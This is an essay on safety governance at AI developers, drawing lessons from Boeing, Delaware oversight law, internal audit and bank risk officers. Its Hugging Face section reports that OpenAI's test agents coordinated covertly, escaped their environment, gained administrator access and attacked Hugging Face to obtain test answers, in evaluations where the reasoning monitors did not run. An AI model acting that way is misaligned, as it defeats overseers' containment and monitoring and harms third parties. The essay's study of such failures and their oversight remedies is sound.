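Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the commercial company does the AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, because a second safety department would duplicate the first and know less about the models, and the committee can already call on the company's employees without charge. But those employees depend on the company's managers for pay and promotion, which makes it awkward for them to build the case against a release their managers want. Even three or four analysts who answered to Kolter would help, and OpenAI could easily afford their salaries.

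Another criticism is that the two boards share directors, who must pursue commercial success on one board and disregard it on the other. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who know the business can also ask better questions, and a hostile nonprofit board could paralyse the company. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties, but this seems a weak remedy for the conflict between them.

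D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company. In late 2025, Kolter was the only one of the committee's four members without a seat on the commercial company's board. D'Angelo is also chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to the coalition. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are also OpenAI customers. Under the California agreement, the commercial company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence on that board.

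The coalition also objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Kolter told O'Brien that the subject runs from bioweapons and cyberattacks to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, pointed out that the vagueness gives the committee more power if it can define its own remit. But in a dispute, managers could argue for a narrower meaning, and the committee would have to win that argument before it reached the question of safety. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by publishing the contract.

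Whitmer's remaining worry, which he discussed with Wiblin, was whether four directors would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Legal drafting can't give them that resolve, although it helps if they don't depend on the company for their next job or for their own firm's products.

### After September 2026

OpenAI filled the second nonprofit-only seat before the late-October deadline. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee. He would attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, as Kolter does. This clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who serve only the nonprofit. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in October 2025. That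 objection would make little sense, since a newcomer has no history on the commercial board.

Christiano also brings the expertise that the coalition had asked for. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that, within a day of joining, Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wants developers to slow down "as necessary" and thinks outsiders should judge them by verifiable behaviour. If the other four members have stayed, two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the commercial board. If the committee decides by majority, those two would still need a vote from one of the three who do.

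The first annual report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission was due around the appointment deadline. The coalition found that none had appeared by early September 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. The coalition had asked for the report to cover how OpenAI defines safety and security, when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had and how it learned of incidents. The agreement requires only a public report, at least once a year, that demonstrates progress, so OpenAI could comply with a document that hardly mentions the committee.

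The committee's role in the year's largest interruptions to training and release is also unknown. In August OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of Astra, its next flagship model, until it had strengthened security, and it said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of their successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI has not publicly credited the committee with either decision. Managers may have acted on their own, or they may have held the model back because they expected the committee to veto it.

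A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would put new pressure on the arrangement because public investors would see the cost of a delayed release in the share price the same day. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The California agreement requires OpenAI to promptly send the attorney general any material amendment to the contract that contains the veto, but it does not require his approval.

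## Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX crashes

OpenAI's committee has a short, mostly confidential record. Boeing's is longer and more public, which makes it a useful test of whether building safety into a board's structure changes how an engineering company works. Boeing's board created a safety committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, and shareholders later obtained further changes through a lawsuit. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of another MAX in flight.

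### What the directors knew

A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. On both aircraft, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

Shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's September 2021 ruling describes the board's conduct in detail, drawing largely on Boeing's own minutes and emails. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true.

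According to that account, no committee of the board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and managers had no standing instruction to report on it. When they briefed directors on the MAX, they focused on production and sales. Boeing had internal safety reviewers and a channel for employees' complaints, but neither had a regular link to the board.

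After the first crash, the directors depended on Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chair. He told them the aircraft was safe. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2018 that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, he told them the article was wrong. The directors first discussed the crash together 25 days after it happened, on a call that Muilenburg had made optional. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they considered an internal investigation and decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs.

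Directors may normally rely on their officers' reports, but the crash of a nearly new 737 MAX gave Boeing's directors a strong reason to ask someone other than Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, whether the aircraft was safe.

### The duty of oversight

The legal basis for the suit goes back to 1996 and a health-care company, Caremark, that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006 and set out two ways to breach it:

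1. The directors made no effort to set up a system of reporting or controls.
2. They had a system but consciously ignored what it told them, including warnings that lawyers call red flags.

In both cases a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. This makes the claim very hard to win. But because the failure must be knowing, it counts as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages.

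Most claims fail before trial. The suit and any money it recovers belong to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must usually show that at least half the board could not judge the matter impartially, for example because those directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves. The shareholder must show this with specific facts, before gaining the right to question witnesses or demand documents as in an ordinary lawsuit. Judges look for an honest effort to oversee the risk, so a mediocre system is usually a sufficient defence, and almost every large company has some committee or periodic report it can cite.

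*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its directors argued that they did not need to monitor food safety because government inspectors already visited the plants. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court replied that complying with regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system" of its own. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee or regular discussion devoted to it.

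Jones Day thought the ruling did not signal a major change in the law. But other cases soon got past the first stage, and Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place Zurn's decision in *Boeing* in a series that followed product-safety disasters. Boeing's directors had made much the same argument as Blue Bell's, pointing out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX. Zurn held that the shareholders had plausible claims of both kinds: that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash, and that it treated that crash as a public relations problem when it should have treated it as a red flag.

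The shareholders could also point to evidence that directors knew what they ought to have done. After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, told reporters that the board had promptly discussed safety, but those discussions did not appear in the records. Shareholders can demand certain company documents before they sue, and if the minutes show no discussion of safety, a judge may infer that there was none. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a law firm commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, therefore advises boards to document their oversight as well as carry it out. This is sensible advice, but a board could follow it by producing better minutes without making anyone safer.

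The reasoning extends easily to an AI developer incorporated in Delaware. A company that depends on a few frontier models resembles one that makes only ice cream, and its directors would be in the same position as Blue Bell's if they had no regular way of hearing about those models' dangerous failures. A serious counterargument is that the Court of Chancery has treated failing to prevent illegal conduct as different from failing to foresee business losses. For this reason, in 2009 it dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on mortgage securities. Food and aircraft makers must follow far more detailed safety laws than AI developers, although a shareholder could cite California's requirement that AI developers follow their published safety frameworks.

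Even if the duty applies, it requires little. A committee that met each quarter, read the test results and followed up on incidents would probably satisfy the duty, even if the committee then approved the release in the earlier example. Only shareholders can sue over a breach, and they can recover only what the company lost.

### The reforms

Boeing's board made most of its changes before the ruling. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report by an expert panel, gives a timeline. A temporary committee reviewed how Boeing designed aircraft between April and August 2019, and during the rest of that year the board:

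- created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee safety in everything from design to production and maintenance
- made safety experience one of the criteria for choosing new directors
- had all engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive
- set up a product safety organisation whose head reported to both the chief engineer and the new committee
- separated the jobs of chair and chief executive
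- required the directors who set executives' pay to consult the safety committee.

In 2020 the board added a rule that let it take back bonuses from executives who compromised safety or negligently supervised someone who did. The company also opened a confidential reporting portal, Speak Up, and extended its safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards.

The shareholders settled their suit in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and a judge approved the settlement in early 2022. According to FPPA (2021), the Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police that led the case with New York State's comptroller, this would be the largest recovery in a Delaware oversight suit. The directors denied wrongdoing and paid none of the money, which went to Boeing. The D&O Diary (2021) quotes a clause that makes their liability insurers responsible for the whole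 sum. Earlier in 2021, Boeing had agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the MAX.

The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case. Boeing also had to write the separation of chair and chief executive into its bylaws. It had separated the roles two years earlier, but the bylaw made the change harder to reverse quietly.

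The settlement's most novel term was an ombudsperson. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, who inspect aircraft and approve designs on its behalf while Boeing pays them. AI developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest, without the unit members' legal duty to a regulator. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the ombudsperson would, for at least five years, give these employees a way to raise concerns. But this "neutral third party" would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, who himself reported to the chief engineer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. An employee with a complaint about senior engineering managers might reasonably have hesitated to raise it.

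Some of Boeing's leaders stayed after the crashes. Calhoun, a director since 2009, became chair in October 2019 and was chief executive from January 2020 until August 2024.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no one knew to check the bolts.

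The crashes involved a design flaw, MCAS, that had passed through certification, and many of the reforms dealt with engineers and certification. The accident involved missing bolts, a lapse on the factory floor, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing had become better at designing aircraft. The lapse still fell within the safety committee's remit, which expressly included manufacture and production.

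Congress had already ordered a broader review in 2020, and the FAA's panel had been working since March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven employee surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its main conclusion was that there was a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and the rest of the workforce (Koenig, 2024). Many employees did not know what the company's safety programmes were for, and people in every type of job doubted that the programmes would last.

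The panel's detailed findings show where information stopped on its way up. Employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to report problems to their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports into the safety management system. Some managers could also investigate complaints from within their own chain of command while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved. A director on the safety committee could therefore read every report she received and still not know about a problem that a mechanic had reported to his supervisor.

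Some reforms had changed little in practice. Boeing had moved the unit members into a separate organisation to protect them from pressure. The panel thought this had helped, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and the written procedures still described the previous structure. Boeing measured its safety training by counting how many employees had completed it, without checking what they had learned.

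Executives' pay had changed only slightly. Under the board's formula, annual bonuses in 2022 came to 116% of target. Product safety contributed five of those percentage points, or about 4% of the total. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards, but this was an easy requirement to meet.

The panel did find that training had become more practical each year and that a scheme that taught volunteers to spread safety methods among their colleagues was working well. It made 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. In September 2024, FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted them all.

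Later assessments were also mixed. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the door-plug failure on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. In September the FAA proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The reorganisation and the ombudsperson should have prevented this kind of pressure. A month later, however, the FAA was satisfied enough with Boeing's progress to let it build more aircraft.

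### Did the structure fail?

One reading of this history is that board committees and experts do not change an engineering company. Boeing's directors had most of what reformers usually ask for, including a specialist committee, relevant expertise, an independent chair and a safety executive. Yet four years after the board created its safety committee, employees were still afraid to report problems, and workers could remove a safety-critical part without leaving a record.

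The other reading is that the reforms needed more time and more force. Boeing's earlier history supports the point about time. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a formal safety management system to be "small". In a 2015 settlement it promised to adopt one, but the FAA did not accept the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft until 2020. The panel quoted James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, as saying that safety culture "emerges gradually" from persistent practical work. The reforms also coincided with the pandemic, and many experienced staff retired.

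But people can say "it needed longer" about almost any disappointing result, and more time would not have fixed a complaints process in which managers investigated their own departments. The case for stronger powers is better. The safety committee had an oversight role, and none of the announced reforms let it veto deliveries. The ombudsperson answered to management, and safety hardly affected bonuses. Each of these weaknesses has a fairly obvious remedy that Boeing had not tried.

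Boeing's history cannot show how much the committee helped, because there is no comparable company that had the same crashes and kept its board unchanged. During the same years, Congress passed a new certification law, the FAA supervised the company more closely, and Boeing redesigned MCAS, so any improvement could have come from those changes. No one can count the accidents the committee may have prevented. The panel did not try to measure the committee's effect and interviewed only one director. The record does disprove the claim that a board committee with expert members is enough to make a company safe within four years. It does not show that the committee was useless, and Boeing's board before the crashes is a good argument for having one.

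The FAA responded to the door-plug failure with a much stronger power than any the board had given its committee. In January 2024 it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing badly needed the revenue from building more, but the FAA kept the cap in place for 21 months, until its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, and then raised it only to 42.

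## What reaches the board: OpenAI's information failures and the case for internal audit

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unlike Boeing's directors, who had believed what Dennis Muilenburg told them after the first 737 MAX crash, OpenAI's directors had stopped believing their chief executive. But they had few ways to check what he told them, and he returned within a week. The company had a different problem in 2026, when its staff saw signs that AI agents were getting out of their test environment, but for eight weeks nobody in charge understood what the signs meant.

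### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Four directors voted to remove Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. Toner and McCauley testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026, CBS News reported. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), Toner told the jury that managers routinely failed to tell directors about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT. In a 2024 podcast, she said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

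Toner testified at trial that Sutskever first came to her with serious concerns and that the directors dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had similar complaints, including a concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Musk's lawyer alleged more specifically that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, said a board cannot accept such conduct. Schizer assumed the allegation was true, so his opinion isn't evidence for it.

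Altman testified that the dismissal shocked him. According to Lopatto (2026), the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to elaborate. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. It found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

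WilmerHale's conclusion can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who withholds information from it even if none of the company's products is unsafe at the time. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it now looks, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its success. But the criticism about the missing inquiry is fair. The directors had complaints from senior colleagues, but nobody independent of Altman had the job of examining the records and telling them whether the complaints were right. They removed him anyway, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors lost their seats, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a 2024 letter to Altman.

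### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran them as agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, in an environment that it believed was isolated. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow the warnings through the company:

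- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and to a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service, responders found evidence of an intrusion with administrator-level access. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.
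- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. It informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly a day later.

Two groups of OpenAI staff had seen a message board by early July, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it when they dealt with the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

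Members of Congress have been harsher. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both alerts, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* quotes Senator Josh Hawley calling this "reckless". The charge is stronger for June than for July. In June the staff knew that agents were moving around the network in ways nobody had intended, and let them continue. In July they took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found, though they did not understand how the agents had worked together.

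At least one warning did reach senior management. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints an investigation by The New York Times, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper did not name the employees, but it saw their messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

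The two episodes therefore call for different remedies. In 2023, directors said the chief executive had not told them things he knew. A source of information that bypassed him would have helped. In 2026, most of the important facts never got beyond a research team and the on-call engineers, so even a candid chief executive could not have passed them on.

OpenAI's account of the period may also be incomplete. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent German researcher found that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site from 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity went further than the company had described.

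### When the directors learned of it

The public record of what OpenAI's directors knew begins after the attack. In its first statement on the incident, dated 21 July, OpenAI said it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls over its infrastructure and their effect on research. The company has not said when the briefings began or whether the committee had heard about the events of May, June and early July.

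In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The company does not appear to have published an answer. The outside investigation could not answer the question either, because OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover how staff handled the earlier alerts.

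Directors cannot have known before 20 July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the company didn't know. They could have heard about the unauthorised internet access in May or the intrusion on 5 July, but there is some reason to doubt that they did. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no release review would have brought the model to the committee.

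This gap matters more at OpenAI than at an ordinary company because OpenAI's directors must consider harm to outsiders, and they can consider only the dangers they hear about.

OpenAI has since changed how staff handle alerts. Its monitoring software should notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop an experiment.

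These are good changes, and the rule about pausing would probably have reversed the decision of 27 June. But the published outline does not specify when directors must be told about an incident. OpenAI could easily add such a requirement, for example by having staff tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model reaches the internet without permission.

### The three-lines model and internal audit

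Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford who also led the 2023 survey of experts on AI safety practices, proposed a more permanent remedy in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). By internal audit he means a team inside the company, independent of senior management, that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. The everyday sense of the phrase is broader and would include any test that a developer runs on its own model.

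Internal audit is one part of the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes and most listed companies use. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

1. **Those who run the risk.** At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release models. They remain responsible for the dangers of their own work.
2. **Those who monitor it.** Specialists in risk, security and compliance advise the researchers and engineers, and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer often leads them.
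3. **Those who audit both.** Internal auditors take no part in building or releasing models. They tell the board whether the controls work.

Separating monitoring from auditing gives directors two accounts to compare. A chief risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to escape its test environment. The head of internal audit would then tell the board whether the method behind that estimate was sound. Schuett wants both because part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear.

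When Schuett wrote, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had internal audit, a chief risk officer or the three-lines model. OpenAI may since have weakened the separation between taking risks and monitoring them. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a software-generated summary of a news article, the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the team's work on catastrophic risks to other groups. If those groups also build the models, they would be monitoring their own work.

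In Schuett's account, the auditors would examine how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for, and sit in on discussions of the results. The people who build a model often run the tests during training, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to proceed. Auditors could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to check how much the tests reveal about behaviour elsewhere. They could hire outside specialists to attack the company's systems. They would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework, since a pause is costly and managers have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are adequate.

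An auditor might well have found one of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had monitoring software that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated these monitors on its internal coding tools. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor who asked in the spring which activities the monitors covered would have found the gap without knowing anything about the agents' behaviour, and could have reported it to the directors.

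The same auditor would have been of little use on 27 June, because a typical audit takes weeks or months. On-call staff had to judge that alert at once, and the attack began two weeks later. Internal audit finds ongoing weaknesses, but a company also needs good rules for emergencies.

### Friction, capture and the shortage of auditors

Schuett acknowledges that auditors take up the time of senior researchers, who may find them annoying or fear that they will expose mistakes. Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that the delay might also have benefited the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The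 example is weak, because an embarrassing demonstration is a different problem from a dangerous model. If a model endangered only outsiders, delaying its release would still cost shareholders money.

Managers can also capture the auditors through informal influence, even if the audit team is independent on the organisation chart. Schuett calls staying independent a constant challenge for every internal audit team. It helps if the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the team's head and sets their pay. Schuett also wants outside auditors to complement the internal team, a combination promised in the White House Accord.

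A board that receives separate reports from internal auditors, external auditors, compliance staff and model testers can develop what auditors call "assurance fatigue". It may also miss a risk because each group assumed another had covered it. Schuett proposes that internal auditors coordinate the other groups, agree on common terms with them and combine reports where possible.

The most serious limit on internal audit is that few people know both AI and auditing. There is also no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. But the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May probably knew the company's systems better than any newly trained auditor would, and it still missed the significance of what it saw.

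Schuett cites studies that link internal audit at ordinary companies to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The results are encouraging, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors, and nobody has yet studied internal audit at a frontier developer.

### Chief risk officers at banks

The evidence on chief risk officers is better, and most of it comes from banks around the 2008 crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010, using an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and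 how often it met.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, which they defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. Banks with a stronger risk function before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. Pay is a clever measure because it shows whether a bank treats its risk officer as someone who can argue with the people making the profits.

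Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) looked more directly at the reporting line in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They found that during 2007 and 2008, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, which mostly meant that they lost less.

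These results support giving a risk officer direct access to directors, but they are correlations, and a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The study of the Dodd-Frank mandate, which largely avoided this problem, found no such benefit. One plausible explanation is that a risk officer helps where the bank wants one, while a bank that doesn't can comply with a mandate by hiring someone nobody listens to. If so, a law for AI developers should require the post and specify its powers. For instance, it could let only the board dismiss the officer and guarantee the officer regular meetings with directors without the chief executive present.

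Both studies also look mainly at results for shareholders, although in 2008 a bank that protected its shareholders often protected other people too.

### Directors' own access

Delaware law gives each director the right to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's job, and the Court of Chancery can enforce that right. But directors need to know what to ask for. For example, an OpenAI director who didn't know about the 27 June alert could not have requested its log.

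Directors can also find it awkward to use this right. Toner said in the 2024 podcast that the directors kept their discussions about Altman secret because they expected him to undermine the board if he found out. Demanding his records would have alerted him. A director's request would attract less attention if the board routinely received such documents, so the more useful reform is a standing requirement to send the board records of every serious safety incident, every decision to continue a test after an alert, and every case in which managers overruled safety staff.

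The law on inspection covers documents, and boards usually reach employees through management. A board could adopt a rule allowing any director on the safety committee to speak privately with any employee. The rule would require few resources, and it would have let a director ask the research team what it had seen in May, but it works only if employees are willing to talk.

### Protected channels for employees

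After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Later in 2024, a group of senators sent the company a letter, released by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking who receives reports from its whistleblower channels. The answer matters because a hotline whose reports go no further than the general counsel or the chief executive adds little to what the board already hears.

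California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate.

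Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The chief executive therefore may not keep these reports from the board. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

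The protection has several gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer in another department who notices something alarming. Directors need to be informed only once a quarter, so if they had already received their spring report, a warning that an employee filed on 26 May 2026 could lawfully have waited until September, two months after the attack. The duty to inform directors applies only to reports made through the channel, so it would not have covered the emails that the two OpenAI employees sent to executives. The directors are presumably those of the commercial company, although the safety committee's chair should also see the reports through his observation rights.

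Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three called this a pretext. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

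The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models, and SB 53 does not list outside researchers among the people to whom employees may safely report. But the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and that could happen even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely accurate, because an engineer who sees two of the incident's investigators lose their jobs may decide to keep quiet about the next incident.

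Schuett's suggestion that internal auditors serve as a contact point for whistleblowers could reduce this conflict, although he notes that this is not a typical role for them. An employee could tell the auditors about a dangerous model without sending secrets outside the company, and the auditors could take the matter to the board without asking a manager's permission. They would also need the authority to keep the employee's name from management, since many Boeing employees avoided a confidential reporting system that they doubted was really anonymous.

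## Approving directors before they serve: the British Senior Managers Regime

Someone on the board has to understand the alerts and audit reports it receives and be willing to act on them. American law leaves the choice of directors almost entirely to the company. In Britain, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it can appoint a chief executive or the chair of its risk committee, and the regulator can later fine or ban that person.

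The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. It responded to a parliamentary commission's finding that senior bankers had escaped blame for the 2008 crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets.

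### Who needs approval, and what the regulators check

Approval covers the most senior executives, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations. It also covers the outside directors who chair the board or its audit, risk, pay and nomination committees, and the senior independent director, to whom colleagues and shareholders can take concerns about the chair. Other outside directors don't need approval, but the bank must make sure they are suitable. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) counts about 7,850 approved posts at the firms the PRA supervises. The previous system required approval for nearly 14,800 people, and the commission thought this distracted regulators from the key decision-makers.

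The fit-and-proper test has three parts:

- **Honesty.** Regulators look at criminal convictions, disciplinary findings and past dismissals, and at whether the candidate has been truthful with regulators before.
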